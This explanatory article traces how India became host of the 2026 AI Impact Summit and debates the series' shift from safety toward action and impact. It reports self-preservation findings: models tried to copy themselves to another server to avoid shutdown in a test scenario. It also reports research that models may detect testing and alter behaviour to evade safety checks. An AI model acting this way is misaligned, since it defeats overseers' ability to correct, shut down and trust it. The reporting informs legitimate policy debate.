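# How India came to host the AI Impact Summit, and why the series stopped being called a safety summit

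## How India came to host the fourth AI summit

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, AI companies and researchers discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. Britain held the first, called the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Others followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. France named its meeting the AI Action Summit and India named its own the AI Impact Summit, both leaving out the word "safety". People disagree about whether the summits also moved away from safety as a subject. India came to host the fourth summit through an invitation from the French president and one sentence at the end of a speech.

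### The meeting at Bletchley Park

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union sent representatives to Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north of London, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States, China and India all came, as did Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. Leading AI companies and experts from universities and civil society joined the talks. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) defines the summit's purpose narrowly as identifying next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

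On the first day the countries agreed a statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most significant capabilities of these models. Such harm could occur if somebody misused a model on purpose, or if a model escaped its developers' control because its behaviour did not match human intent. The countries were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop risk-based policies at home, and they said that the companies building the most powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility for safety.

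The same document also has a good deal about development. The signatories wanted AI to serve health, education and food security, and they welcomed policies to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. In the closing paragraph, they hoped that AI could be "harnessed responsibly for good and for all". Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, later used almost the same words, "Harnessing AI Responsibly, for Good, and for All", to describe the consensus India had reached during its 2023 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. The themes that became prominent in Paris and Delhi were therefore already present at Bletchley, though they were secondary there.

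The signatories also looked ahead to "future international AI Safety Summits", evidently expecting the name to last, but they set no procedure for choosing hosts. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), a press release from the opening day, named South Korea as co-host of a small virtual summit within six months and France as host of the next in-person meeting in a year. The French meeting took place fifteen months after Bletchley. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described the meeting's title as a move away from an exclusive focus on safety.

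### The invitation to co-chair

In November 2024, France made its earliest invitation to India on public record, which was to attend the AI summit in France. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, was in Rio de Janeiro for the G20 summit on 19 November when he told reporters, "I have invited India, China, the United States and the major countries involved". *Trump and Musk invited to an AI summit in France, says Macron*, in the English-language newspaper The Connexion, focused mostly on the two Americans. Macron and Modi met in Rio the same day, and Modi welcomed Macron's initiative in organising the AI summit, according to *Indian PM Modi interacts with world leaders on G20 Summit sidelines* (Vyas, 2024).

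A week later France briefed its European partners in a note that the Council of the European Union circulated as *AI Action Summit* (2024). The note lists France as the only host, with no mention of India as co-chair. A French special envoy, Anne Bouverot, was running the preparations and reporting to a steering committee with government members from every continent.

Clara Chappaz, the French minister responsible for AI, announced to journalists after a cabinet meeting on 15 January 2025 that the Paris summit "will be co-chaired with India", according to an Agence France-Presse report published by Firstpost as *Modi, Macron, Musk & Trump* (2025). Nine days later, a spokesman for India's foreign ministry said that Macron had invited Modi to co-chair and India had accepted, as NDTV reported in *PM Modi To Participate As Co-Chair At AI Summit In France* (2025). Modi thanked Macron for the invitation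 in his speech in Paris. Neither government appears to have published the date of the invitation.

The first change of name in the series' move away from safety was a French decision, and India joined as co-chair of a summit that France had largely designed. Chappaz spoke less than four weeks before the summit opened, long after the French had settled on the word "action". Their working groups had been meeting since June 2024, and the November note to European governments already outlined the programme, with five topics and three likely results (open and inclusive AI, environmentally sustainable AI, and a clearer system of global governance). Indian officials may have had some influence earlier through the steering committee.

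Chappaz gave no reason for the choice of India in the remarks that Agence France-Presse quoted. Macron came closest to giving one in a speech to French ambassadors that January, when he said that he wanted a dialogue on AI with all powers and listed India, the United States, China and the Gulf states among the countries with a key role to play. He added that Modi would make a major visit to France.

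Trisha Ray, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, took up that last point and traced the invitation to the Franco-Indian strategic partnership, whose twenty-fifth anniversary had brought a run of high-level visits. Modi was guest of honour at the Bastille Day celebrations in July 2023, and Macron was chief guest at India's Republic Day the following January. The two governments had also signed a memorandum on digital cooperation, which covered AI, high-performance computing and digital public infrastructure, the state-backed systems for identity, payments and data exchange that India promotes abroad. Ray also saw some convergence on regulation, as India's competition authority was considering its own version of the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest technology platforms.

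Commentators also pointed to India's record in other forums. The Indian business site Inc42 noted in *India To Host Next AI Action Summit* (2025) that under India's presidency the G20 had endorsed a "pro-innovation" approach to governing AI. India then hosted the 2023 meeting of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental forum on responsible AI, where members called for fairer access to the resources that AI research needs. India later chaired the partnership's council. In his foreword to GPAI's report (2024) on its New Delhi summit that year, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for electronics and information technology, presented India as ready to take a leading place in AI innovation.

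There was also a complaint that the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, had been "symbolic at best" at Bletchley, in Ray's words. At least eight of the 28 countries there were from the Global South, including India, so the complaint makes more sense if it was about influence rather than attendance. France invited ninety countries to the Paris summit and made India co-chair.

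The bilateral explanation looks strongest. A wish to answer the complaint about Bletchley would explain why France wanted a co-chair from the Global South, but not why it chose India over Brazil or Kenya. France already had a close relationship with India, and the summit was part of wider diplomacy between them. AI takes up two of the thirty-one paragraphs, the first and the nineteenth, in the joint statement on Modi's visit published by PMIndia (2025), the website of the prime minister's office. Much of the rest concerns submarines, jet engines, nuclear reactors, trade and student mobility.

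### 11 February 2025

Four days before leaders met in Paris, India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, briefed the press in Delhi on what his government expected from the summit. He said AI applications should be designed, developed, deployed and used in a safe, humane, responsible and trustworthy manner (Lokmat Times, 2025). His statement follows the opening of the Bletchley Declaration almost word for word, so Indian officials were still using the language of safety just before the Paris summit.

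Modi's emphasis was different. Macron had asked him to open the plenary session at the Grand Palais, and his first example of a problem with AI was bias in training data. According to the text published by PMIndia, he said that an AI app can explain a medical report in plain language, but if a user asks it to draw someone writing with their left hand, it will probably draw a right-handed writer, because right-handed people dominate the training data.

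He argued that because AI is developing at unprecedented speed and countries depend on one another for it, they need common standards that address risks and build trust. But governance, he said, "is not just about managing risks and rivalries". It also means promoting innovation, using it for the global good, and ensuring access for everyone, above all in the Global South, where computing power, skilled people, data and money are scarcest. He proposed pooling resources, developing open-source systems, building better data sets and rooting the technology in local conditions. He offered India as a working example, saying it had built digital public infrastructure for 1.4 billion people at very low cost, was providing start-ups and researchers with affordable computing power, and was preparing its own large language model.

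That argument depends largely on how it defines governance. If governing AI means restraining the most powerful models, the countries that build them matter most, and India was not yet one of them. But if governance also includes spreading the benefits, India had as good a claim to lead as anyone, because it has run cheap digital services for a very large and mostly poor population. Modi put this less bluntly, saying that India was ready to share its experience and expertise.

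Modi named cybersecurity, disinformation and deepfakes as risks, and he also spoke about lost jobs and the energy that AI consumes. Two of these overlap with the concerns of the Bletchley Declaration. He did not mention biotechnology, and he addressed the loss of human control only briefly. Near the end, he said that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, and he offered the reassurance that humans alone hold the key to their future. At Bletchley, however, his government had joined others in treating the control of advanced AI as an open problem that needed urgent research.

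Modi made India's offer to host in his closing address at the Paris summit. He welcomed two new French-backed bodies, an AI foundation and a council for sustainable AI, and asked for the Global Partnership on AI to become more inclusive of the Global South. Then, to keep up the momentum from Paris, he said that "India would be happy to host the next Summit", according to PMIndia's text of the address. He did not propose a date, theme or name.

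Macron's office confirmed the same day that India would be the next host, according to Business Recorder's *India to host next AI summit* (2025). Indian statements soon dropped the conditional wording too. The Embassy of India in Paris (2025) wrote in its release on the day's events that the prime minister had announced that India "will be hosting the next AI Summit". At a press conference with Misri that day, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), also spoke of the summit as settled. According to an agency report on LatestLY (2025), he said that India would hold it later that year and promised that the Global South would be adequately represented. France welcomed India's hosting in the two countries' joint statement on 12 February.

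India became the host quite informally. The series has no rule for choosing a host, and no other country seems to have put itself forward in public. Because nobody formally appoints the host, it can change the summit's name without asking permission. France had got the Paris summit in much the same way, down to the words "happy to host", although in 2023 the British had announced the next hosts on the opening day. In Paris the news was easy to miss. Ray's article for the Atlantic Council, which appeared the same week and discussed India's part in the summit at length, ended by saying that the next host had "yet to be announced", though that line may have been out of date by publication. She added that the host's commitment, resources and priorities determine how a summit turns out.

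India inherited a looser coalition than the one that had met in 2023. At the third summit, in Paris, sixty signatories, including India and the African Union, endorsed the main text, a leaders' statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States did not sign, and neither did the United Kingdom, which had founded the series. Ray goes rather far in calling this the breakdown of the agreement from Bletchley Park. Declining to sign a new statement is different from withdrawing from an old one, and both countries were still listed in the version of the Declaration that the British government updated on 13 February.

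### The new name and the later date

For some weeks the Indian summit had no name. Inc42 assumed it would be the next "AI Action Summit", while Business Recorder called it only the next international summit on AI. Ray still called the Paris summit the third AI Safety Summit.

The earliest known dated use of the name "AI Impact Summit" is from 28 May 2025, when the government's citizen-participation site, MyGov, opened its *Logo Design Contest for the AI Impact Summit* (2025). Officials must have settled on the name somewhat earlier, because they told competitors that a panel would judge each logo partly on how well it suited the name. They could have chosen it at any point in the period of about three and a half months between the Paris offer and the contest.

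Under the competition brief, designers had to express three ideas, including "Trust through safety and ethics" and India's ambition to shape frontier AI for shared prosperity. The panel would also reward designs that conveyed optimism about AI's potential. The brief thus presented safety as a source of trust in a technology that the organisers wanted people to welcome. Krishnan said more plainly at an event in December that India had tried to move away from "the emphasis on safety" (CSIS, *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan*, 2025).

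From 6 to 30 June the government asked the public for ideas about the summit's themes, focus areas and results, but it had already fixed the title. The invitation, MyGov's *Public Consultation* (2025), called the meeting the AI Impact Summit 2026. It presented the meeting as the next in the series after Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, and promised a "strategic shift, from action to measurable impact". The year in the title is the first clear sign that the summit would not take place in 2025, the date Krishnan had given in Paris.

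Vaishnaw made the month public on 30 July, when he told the lower house of India's parliament that the summit would be in February 2026, according to ANI's *India to host AI Impact Summit in February 2026* (2025). Within a week, the law firm Crowell & Moring told its clients in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Governance* (2025) that the dates were 19 and 20 February, and explained the new title as a step beyond the "Safety" and "Action" of earlier meetings. The firm also counted a summit in Rwanda as part of the series, a sign that the series was loosely defined.

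Officials repeated those two dates in October when they presented the winning logo, which is based on the Ashoka Chakra, the wheel on the Indian flag. The Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 Logo Unites Ethics, Heritage, and Modern AI Vision* (2025) reports 599 entries. By December the programme had grown to five days, 16 to 20 February, and the Press Information Bureau (2025) was describing the summit as the first in the series to be held in the Global South. The organisers added a sixth day after the summit had begun.

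The government does not seem to have publicly explained why "later this year" became the following February. India had volunteered without a date or a programme and would have needed time to arrange both, and February put the Delhi summit a year after the Paris one. The French summit had also slipped, from November 2024, the date the British announced at Bletchley, to February 2025.

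## Why the organisers chose "action" and then "impact"

Two governments each changed the summit's title. Indian documents describe only the second change, "from action to impact", while commentators usually treat both changes as a single move "from safety to impact".

### France's reasons

Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy, explained the French name seven months before the Paris summit, in a July 2024 interview for the podcast of the Washington AI Network (2024). The host, Tammy Haddad, asked whether France had changed the name because of the gap between haves and have-nots in AI. Bouverot gave two further reasons. She said that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks", which keeps people from being "on the front foot". The organisers chose "action" because, after two summits, they wanted to show people that they were "not just meeting to meet".

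Her impatience was mostly with voluntary commitments. Two months earlier, in Seoul, sixteen technology companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to identify, assess and manage severe risks from their models. Bouverot wanted no more such promises, though she did want to take stock of the existing ones. When Haddad objected that "voluntary" means nobody is checking, Bouverot agreed that the public might simply have to trust the companies. She proposed technical standards, with companies reporting publicly on how well they met them. Her plans for Paris still included testing, and she wanted testers to publish their results, except where national security was at stake, so that people in countries without a testing institute could follow the work.

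But she called "public interest AI" the main goal. By this she meant helping countries without their own AI industry, in Africa, Latin America, Southeast Asia and parts of Europe, get access to computing power, data and practical training. She didn't want a conversation for "the happy few", and she didn't think citizens would get much from a summit about frontier models or red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. She preferred to talk about how AI could detect cancers, change education and help with climate change.

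Bouverot also seems to have thought the largest risks less pressing than the hosts at Bletchley had. In the interview, which took place on the day of a worldwide computer outage, she pointed out that flights are not delayed when a chatbot fails to answer. She thought the danger lay in particular uses, such as AI in aviation, and that each industry should have its own procedures. Shortly before the Paris summit, in February 2025, she went further and said there was no evidence at that time of a risk that AI would escape human control. This claim was easier to defend for products in everyday use than for laboratory tests. Two months earlier, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, had reported that some models tried to copy themselves to another server when they faced shutdown in a fictional scenario.

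### India's case for "impact"

The Indian argument starts from the many agreements governments have already made about AI. IndiaAI's *About the Summit*, a page on the summit's official website, lists several, including the G20's AI principles, resolutions from the United Nations and GPAI, an African declaration and the Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI. Yet a few countries and companies still hold most of the resources for building AI, and the organisers say this divide is widening. As a result, too few systems suit local languages and cultures. If that is right, another declaration will not help much, and the organisers promised to move from political statements to "demonstrable impact".

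MyGov had published a shorter version of this argument in the June 2025 consultation, promising that the summit would help communities in the developing world to shape AI as well as benefit from it. On 16 December, an Indian minister of state turned the argument into a history of the series in a speech at the UN's New York headquarters, published by the Permanent Mission of India to the UN as *Hon’ble Minister of State’s Speech on “From Action to Impact”* (2025). The minister called Bletchley "a necessary starting point" that established trust among governments, and said that Seoul had added ethics and inclusion and Paris had focused on how to put principles into practice. The minister argued that the question for billions of people was now whether AI improved their health care, helped farmers to manage climate risk or made schools better, so future summits should measure success by "the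 number of lives we improve" rather than the number of declarations.

The minister added that emerging economies will have most of AI's future users and produce most of its data, so their needs should shape the technology and they should set more of the agenda. They also start with less computing power, data, talent and capital.

In this history, nobody rejects safety, and the summits cover it first before moving on to other subjects. Moving on would make sense if Bletchley's work was largely done, but the countries there had only just agreed to start building a shared understanding of the risks.

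On the "About" page, the organisers named lost jobs, bias and rising energy use as "perils" of AI, but did not mention biological weapons or loss of human control. The summit had three guiding principles, or "sutras" (People, Planet and Progress), and seven themes, or "chakras", one of which was "Safe and Trusted AI". That theme's stated aim was to enable all countries to take part in overseeing AI while innovation continued, so the organisers treated safety partly as another question of access.

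S. Krishnan of MeitY made a demographic case for urgency. In a September 2025 speech that Trisha Ray quoted for the Atlantic Council, he called AI "probably the last opportunity" for the countries of the Global South "to truly grow rich and prosperous before they grow old". A country with a young population has many workers for each dependant, but it loses that advantage as birth rates fall and people age. In a video for GZERO Media's *India's race to leverage AI by 2047*, he tied the argument to India's goal of becoming a developed country by 2047. In edited excerpts from an address, published as *S. Krishnan, Secretary, Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology*, he said India had built the summit around "measurable, visible impact" because this demographic window was closing.

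He was more specific at CSIS in December about where the growth might come from. A country with too few doctors could use diagnostic tools to get better results from the doctors it has. Banks could analyse the digital payments a vegetable seller receives to judge whether to lend to someone with no credit history, which would make small loans cheaper. He also thought that Indians had less to fear from AI than people in rich countries, because it threatens office jobs, which make up a smaller share of work in India.

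Krishnan then gave the most direct official explanation of the name, saying that India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit because Modi had repeatedly said people should look at AI with a positive outlook and not with fear. Jayaraman (2025), in *ORF and India’s UN Mission Host High-Level Event*, reported a similar remark by Krishnan in New York, that the prime minister had personally stressed the need to focus on impact. It isn't clear whether Modi picked the word "impact", but his officials credited him with the thinking behind it.

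The demographic argument is probably the strongest part of the Indian case because it identifies what a country could lose by waiting. If Krishnan is right, a country that waits for others to settle every question about safety may lose its chance of prosperity for good. However, he gave the CSIS audience no estimate of how much growth he expected from AI, and "last opportunity" is a forecast about every later technology as well as AI. The argument is also about adopting AI quickly, and has less bearing on whether governments should restrain the few companies that build the most powerful models, since a farmer or a clinic can benefit from much simpler ones.

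Abhishek Singh, one of the summit's lead organisers, made a related distinction. He headed the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme for computing power, data, models and skills. In an interview for Oxford Policy Pod's *From Safety to Impact* (2025), he argued for global rules that put responsible use ahead of restrictions on development. In South Asian Herald's *In Conversation with Rajesh Mehta* (2026), he said that AI "must be the great equalizer". He said India was treating AI as it had treated its identity and payment systems, as a public good that people could use in their own languages.

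Singh made his best-known remarks on safety shortly before the summit, in Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*. "The conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park," he said, and "over the last two years, the worst has not come true". He also said that the organisers still recognised the risks and that the safety and security of frontier models remained "on the table". Two years without a catastrophe is weak evidence about more capable future models, but Singh used it to explain the summit's priorities and did not deny the danger.

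Singh also told Transformer that the summit's main goals were for countries to discuss how to use AI to empower people and promote innovation, and how to widen access to computing power, data and algorithms. India would also present itself as "the service provider for AI for the whole world". The focus on impact was therefore partly commercial, because India's strength is in providing IT services and building applications, and it has more to sell at a summit about using AI than at one about frontier models.

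### Indian commentators who welcomed the word

Kamal Madishetty, an assistant professor at Rishihood University, liked "impact" because it raises the question "impact for whom?" In a News18 column that also appeared on QOSHE as *AI Impact Summit* (2026), he complained that others had long treated developing countries as markets and sources of data, and seldom let them set the agenda. He considered debates about catastrophic misuse vital, but wrote that for much of the world the more immediate question is whether AI can improve farming, health care and public services. He called the move from safety to impact "an expansion of ambition" and said it did not mean rejecting caution.

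Amit Kumar, a researcher at RIS, a New Delhi think tank on developing countries, argued in *Beyond ‘Safety’* (Kumar, 2026) that because people are adopting AI quickly despite concerns about safety, the debate had to go beyond safety and consider how to steer AI towards good results. He put the share of the world's population using generative AI at about 16 per cent, with nearly 25 per cent in the Global North and 14 per cent in the Global South. These figures could equally support more work on safety, since a fault in a widely used system reaches more people. Kumar also went further than most officials when he praised the summit for lifting fears "perpetuated in terms of safety".

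*India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from the defence think tank MP-IDSA, offers better evidence that declarations achieve too little. It notes that only about a quarter of the countries that signed UNESCO's recommendation on AI had put its policy tools into practice. It argues that the Delhi summit should produce measurable results with deadlines, and suggests a shared pool of computing power for researchers in the Global South.

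They also distrusted the language of safety. They warned that governments that control advanced AI could use vague standards of "safe" or "responsible" AI to deny it to developing countries. They therefore wanted clear and transparent definitions, along with close scrutiny of high-risk uses such as surveillance. This helps explain why "safety" can sound less neutral in New Delhi than in London, since a country that buys or borrows its most advanced technology may see a safety rule as a reason for others to withhold it.

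### Three claims in one word

People who defend "impact" usually want at least one of three things: results instead of statements, more attention to AI's benefits than to its risks, or more influence for developing countries and less for a few powers. Bouverot had already made versions of all three arguments for "action". India added the demographic deadline and its own digital services as a working example. The three arguments are easy to confuse, but a person can accept any one of them and reject the other two.

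Organisers can want practical results from a summit that focuses on risk rather than benefits. At Bletchley, AI companies agreed to give governments early access to their models for safety tests, and Britain announced a permanent body to carry out such tests. A summit on a benefit of AI, such as its use in hospitals, could easily end with only a statement.

An interest in AI's benefits doesn't do much for poor countries by itself either. Better cancer detection would be as welcome in Nairobi as in Paris, but might reach only Paris if Kenyan hospitals lacked the equipment or data to use it.

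Developing countries with more influence could still choose to discuss safety. Brazil co-chaired the Delhi working group on safe and trusted AI with Japan. According to Transformer, Rachel Adams, who founded a South African centre on AI governance, planned to use the summit to launch a Global South research network on AI safety with several partner organisations. She thought mainstream safety discussions had left out expertise from the Global South, which is a reason to widen those discussions rather than drop them.

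Organisers who judge summits by visible results will tend to favour projects that deliver benefits over work that prevents harm, even if they value both, because officials can count a farmer's extra harvest but not an attack that never happened.

The distinction also helps resolve a disagreement among Indians after the summit. In June 2026 Carnegie India released a conversation between Nidhi Singh and Balaraman Ravindran (2026), which it presented as correcting the idea that India had moved away from safety. Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, had led the working group on safe and trusted AI. Krishnan, however, had said that India was trying to move away from the *emphasis* on safety. Both accounts can be right, because a government can keep a subject on the agenda while giving it less weight.

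### How the organisers meant to measure impact

The organisers promised "measurable" impact without saying what they would measure. The consultation text, the "About" page and the minister's UN speech contain no indicators or targets. Gregory Allen of CSIS asked Krishnan what he was doing to ensure real impact, "other, of course, than having it in the name". Krishnan replied that the summit would set an agenda for governments, companies and civil society, show off useful applications and spread access to AI resources. These might all have an impact, but none of them is a way to measure it. The promise was no more specific during the summit week, when India's ambassador to Japan spoke of "deployable, scalable, and measurable" solutions (Mallick, 2026, *Speech by Ambassador Nagma M. Mallick at the Curtain Raiser Event*).

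*The Global South can shape AI in practical terms*, a post on the AI policy site of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, offered a workable method. It recommended that delegates bring evidence instead of statements of intent. They would record a baseline, evaluate each project openly and look for improvements such as more accurate diagnoses, larger harvests or faster processing of benefit claims. They would also check that the gains had not reduced fairness or human oversight.

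After the summit, officials mostly cited attendance and investment. Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) records the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw speaking on 20 February about the turnout from around the world and investment commitments of more than $250 billion. A month later, in Swissnex's *Looking Forward to Advancing New Delhi Summit Commitments with Switzerland*, Abhishek Singh cited more than 500,000 participants and 500 sessions, as well as an online platform with more than 80 examples of AI in use, from 30 countries. The platform comes closer to what the organisers had promised, though a collection of examples doesn't show how many people are better off.

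Singh described the summit's declaration, which 92 countries had endorsed, as "a major achievement". Three months earlier, the minister of state had told the UN audience that declarations were no longer the measure of success. Nobody could have shown within a month that lives had improved, but the organisers could have recorded conditions in February 2026 and set a date for checking them again. Singh did name one thing he hoped to have ready by the next summit, in Geneva: a framework for sharing computing power among countries. He called that meeting the "AI Impact Summit" too.

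## What critics said the new names signalled

Two groups criticised the new names. Researchers and campaigners who worry about advanced AI said that the hosts had demoted safety. Digital rights and human rights advocates said that words like "action" and "impact" helped governments and companies avoid scrutiny of harm they were already causing. Both groups accused the French and Indian hosts of putting business first, but they disagreed about how good the original safety summit was and what should replace the later ones.

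### Reactions to "action"

Critics began complaining about safety's reduced role before the Paris summit opened. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's best-known textbook, said that people concerned about safety thought the French had "downgraded" it. Safety was now one of five themes whose sessions ran in parallel, and the agenda did not mention that an AI system might escape human control. Russell suspected that France was promising companies not to over-regulate them. Andrea Miotti, who runs Control AI, a non-profit that campaigns on AI's threat to human survival, thought the organisers were turning a safety summit into "a French industry fair".

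The critics had some grounds for suspicion. The French government and Mistral, the country's leading AI company, had lobbied for softer rules in the European Union's AI Act, and the summit included a business event at France's largest start-up hub. France had a commercial interest in a lighter agenda, though that doesn't mean Bouverot's stated reasons were insincere.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted much of the French programme and called spreading AI's benefits around the world "a very important mission that I embrace completely". But he was concerned about losing control of AI, and pointed to recent experiments in which models seemed to act to preserve themselves. Bengio had led the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of Bletchley. Experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was, but he thought the harm could be severe enough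 to justify precautions before they agreed. Bouverot preferred to work from "whatever level of consensus is reached". Her approach is sensible when governments can correct a mistake later, but Bengio worried that they might be unable to reverse a loss of control.

Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, suggested combining the two aims by having countries promise to follow good safety practice in return for help with AI. A recipient might see this as the kind of condition that MP-IDSA's analysts later warned about.

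Other researchers were glad to see the subject change. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said that concern about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) had "drowned out" other concerns. She also doubted that such talk helped policymakers see what they could do now. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who had attended Bletchley, called its focus on existential risk "really problematic". Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, had made a similar point in London on the summit's opening day, asking whether it is not "existential for him" when an old man loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. Mitchell's doubt about practical use seems overstated, since Bletchley did produce an agreement on testing models before release, but her point that existential risk drew attention away from other concerns is harder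 to dismiss.

After the summit, the AI analyst and forecaster Peter Wildeford wrote in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that France's wish to change the subject was "apparent from the name alone". He also had stronger evidence than the name. The organisers had moved the International AI Safety Report to a side event, although France was among the countries that supported it. The leaders' statement did not repeat the warning made at Bletchley about deliberate misuse and loss of control. The organisers also sought no new safety promises from companies, which he considered a main purpose of such summits. Governments could use a summit to press companies to define when a model becomes dangerous enough to need safeguards, test whether models have reached that point, and plan what to do if they have, because a company acting alone has little reason to invest more in this work.

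Yet the earlier promises still had an effect. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI all published new safety commitments before the Paris summit, and Wildeford credited the summit with prompting them. But Mistral had not produced the safety framework it promised at Seoul, and nobody seemed to mind. Wildeford expected India to repeat France's mistakes by default because its approach to AI looked similar, though he also thought the general mood would change again.

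Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, complained that Paris had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, used the same metaphor but welcomed the change. He considered loss of control a speculative distraction, but he wanted governments to keep testing whether advanced models could help people make biological weapons, attack computers and spread disinformation. He approved when Britain, which had founded the summit series, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute soon after Paris.

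MacCarthy's position shows that someone can dislike the word "safety" and still want close scrutiny of frontier models. But he gave Paris too much credit for refocusing on what he called genuine risks. If Wildeford is right, the leaders' statement passed over deliberate misuse as well as loss of control.

### Safety at an "impact" summit

Trisha Ray returned to the subject for the Atlantic Council in late 2025, after India had published its seven themes. She found the aim of impact compelling, but criticised the organisers for making safety a separate theme when, in her view, all the others depended on it.

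She gave the example of a system that advises smallholders on pests and on which crops to plant for the expected weather. If its developers trained it to minimise average error, it could perform well in ordinary seasons and fail in an extreme one, while its advice sounded equally certain in both. A large farm may survive one bad season, but a smallholder who trusted the forecast could be ruined. Ray's point is that when conditions are uncertain, a project can minimise error and still hurt the people it was meant to help.

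This is an effective reply to the organisers because it accepts their goal. However, the safety in Ray's example is mostly reliable engineering, and an organiser could agree with all of it and still leave biological weapons and loss of control off the programme. Her other evidence concerns frontier models more directly. An October 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report described research suggesting that AI systems may detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Ray feared that more capable models could evade national safety tests in this way, which would matter a great deal to a country that imports its most advanced AI. She also noted that India's AI Safety Institute was so far missing from the summit's agenda.

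Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, which organises international discussions on AI governance, told Transformer shortly before the Delhi summit that he feared "a dilution of what was started at Bletchley". He said a good consultant would tell organisers with seven chakras to push one thing, or perhaps two. Abhishek Singh did not see the problem and called the agenda "wide and comprehensive".

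Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative doubted that a bigger meeting could handle the hardest subjects. She asked why an AI superpower would discuss AI and national security with a country that was nowhere near building such systems. She and her co-authors had proposed splitting the series into a core group of leading countries and companies, which would work on the safety of advanced AI, and a broader track on using AI in the public interest. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) also recommends that the summits keep the governance of advanced AI at their core, either as the only theme or as a separate track. It notes that the G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN already hold broader discussions.

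The size of the meeting may matter less than these proposals assume. Transformer credited the small groups at Bletchley and Seoul with achieving concrete commitments, but companies made the commitments at Seoul, and a later host could have asked for more regardless of how many governments attended.

A smaller core group would also revive the old complaint that AI safety has done a poor job of including the Global South. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, agreed with Rachel Adams on this point and called it "a flaw". Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records the launch in Delhi of the network that Adams had helped to plan. At the launch, Urvashi Aneja, founder of the research group Digital Futures Lab, said that AI was spreading quickly through critical sectors in countries whose institutions have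 little capacity to oversee it. People in those countries may be the first to experience the failures, but most of those countries would have no seat in a core group of countries that build frontier models.

In June 2026, Balaraman Ravindran gave the fullest reply to the charge that India had dropped safety. In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (2026), he argued that existential risk was the wrong subject to open with in countries where AI could improve basic health care and education. He said nobody should start the conversation with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk". He gave no source for this one-in-a-million figure and probably did not mean it literally.

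But the argument is much stronger if the risk is that small. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of AI causing a society-wide catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. His estimate covers more kinds of disaster than extinction, but it is at least a hundred thousand times higher. If he is even roughly right, people in poor countries have as much reason as anyone to hear about the risk early. Ravindran himself said that new models' ability to find and exploit software flaws unaided had taken people by surprise, and that India had to rely on foreign models to defend itself.

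Ravindran also said that more than 60 per cent of the summit's events had contributed to safe AI. He counted discussions of access and cross-border collaboration, so the figure shows little about how much time went to severe risks. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) gives a more plausible account, in which safety no longer framed the whole meeting but "still played a part".

### "Impact" as a way to avoid scrutiny

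Amber Sinha, who writes on law and technology, made one of the earliest arguments about India as host in *India Will Host the Next Global AI Summit* (Sinha, 2025), published on 7 March 2025, before the summit had a public name. He said that even the name of the Paris meeting had signalled a deliberate shift from safety and regulation to innovation. He thought this shift would suit the Indian government, which regulated AI lightly even in health care and facial recognition. At a summit about innovation, investment and access, he argued, India could lead the global discussion of AI while avoiding questions about its weak legal protections at home.

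He also thought that Modi's government sought to lead international forums as "prestige projects". Hosting let it show off national systems such as Aadhaar, the biometric identity scheme, and he recalled that coverage of India's digital infrastructure during its G20 presidency had been reverent. But he saw a real opportunity for the Global South, because India had enough negotiating power to change the debate and good reason to promote open-source models and neglected languages.

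Sinha showed that the change of subject was convenient for India, but not that India wanted it for that reason. France had changed the subject first. His prediction could have failed if India had used its summit to examine its own use of AI. In February 2026 he judged that the shift had reached "its logical conclusion". In *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, Sinha (2026) described both the Paris and Delhi meetings as trade events designed mainly to attract investment, and said India had reduced "democratising" AI to giving domestic companies more data and infrastructure.

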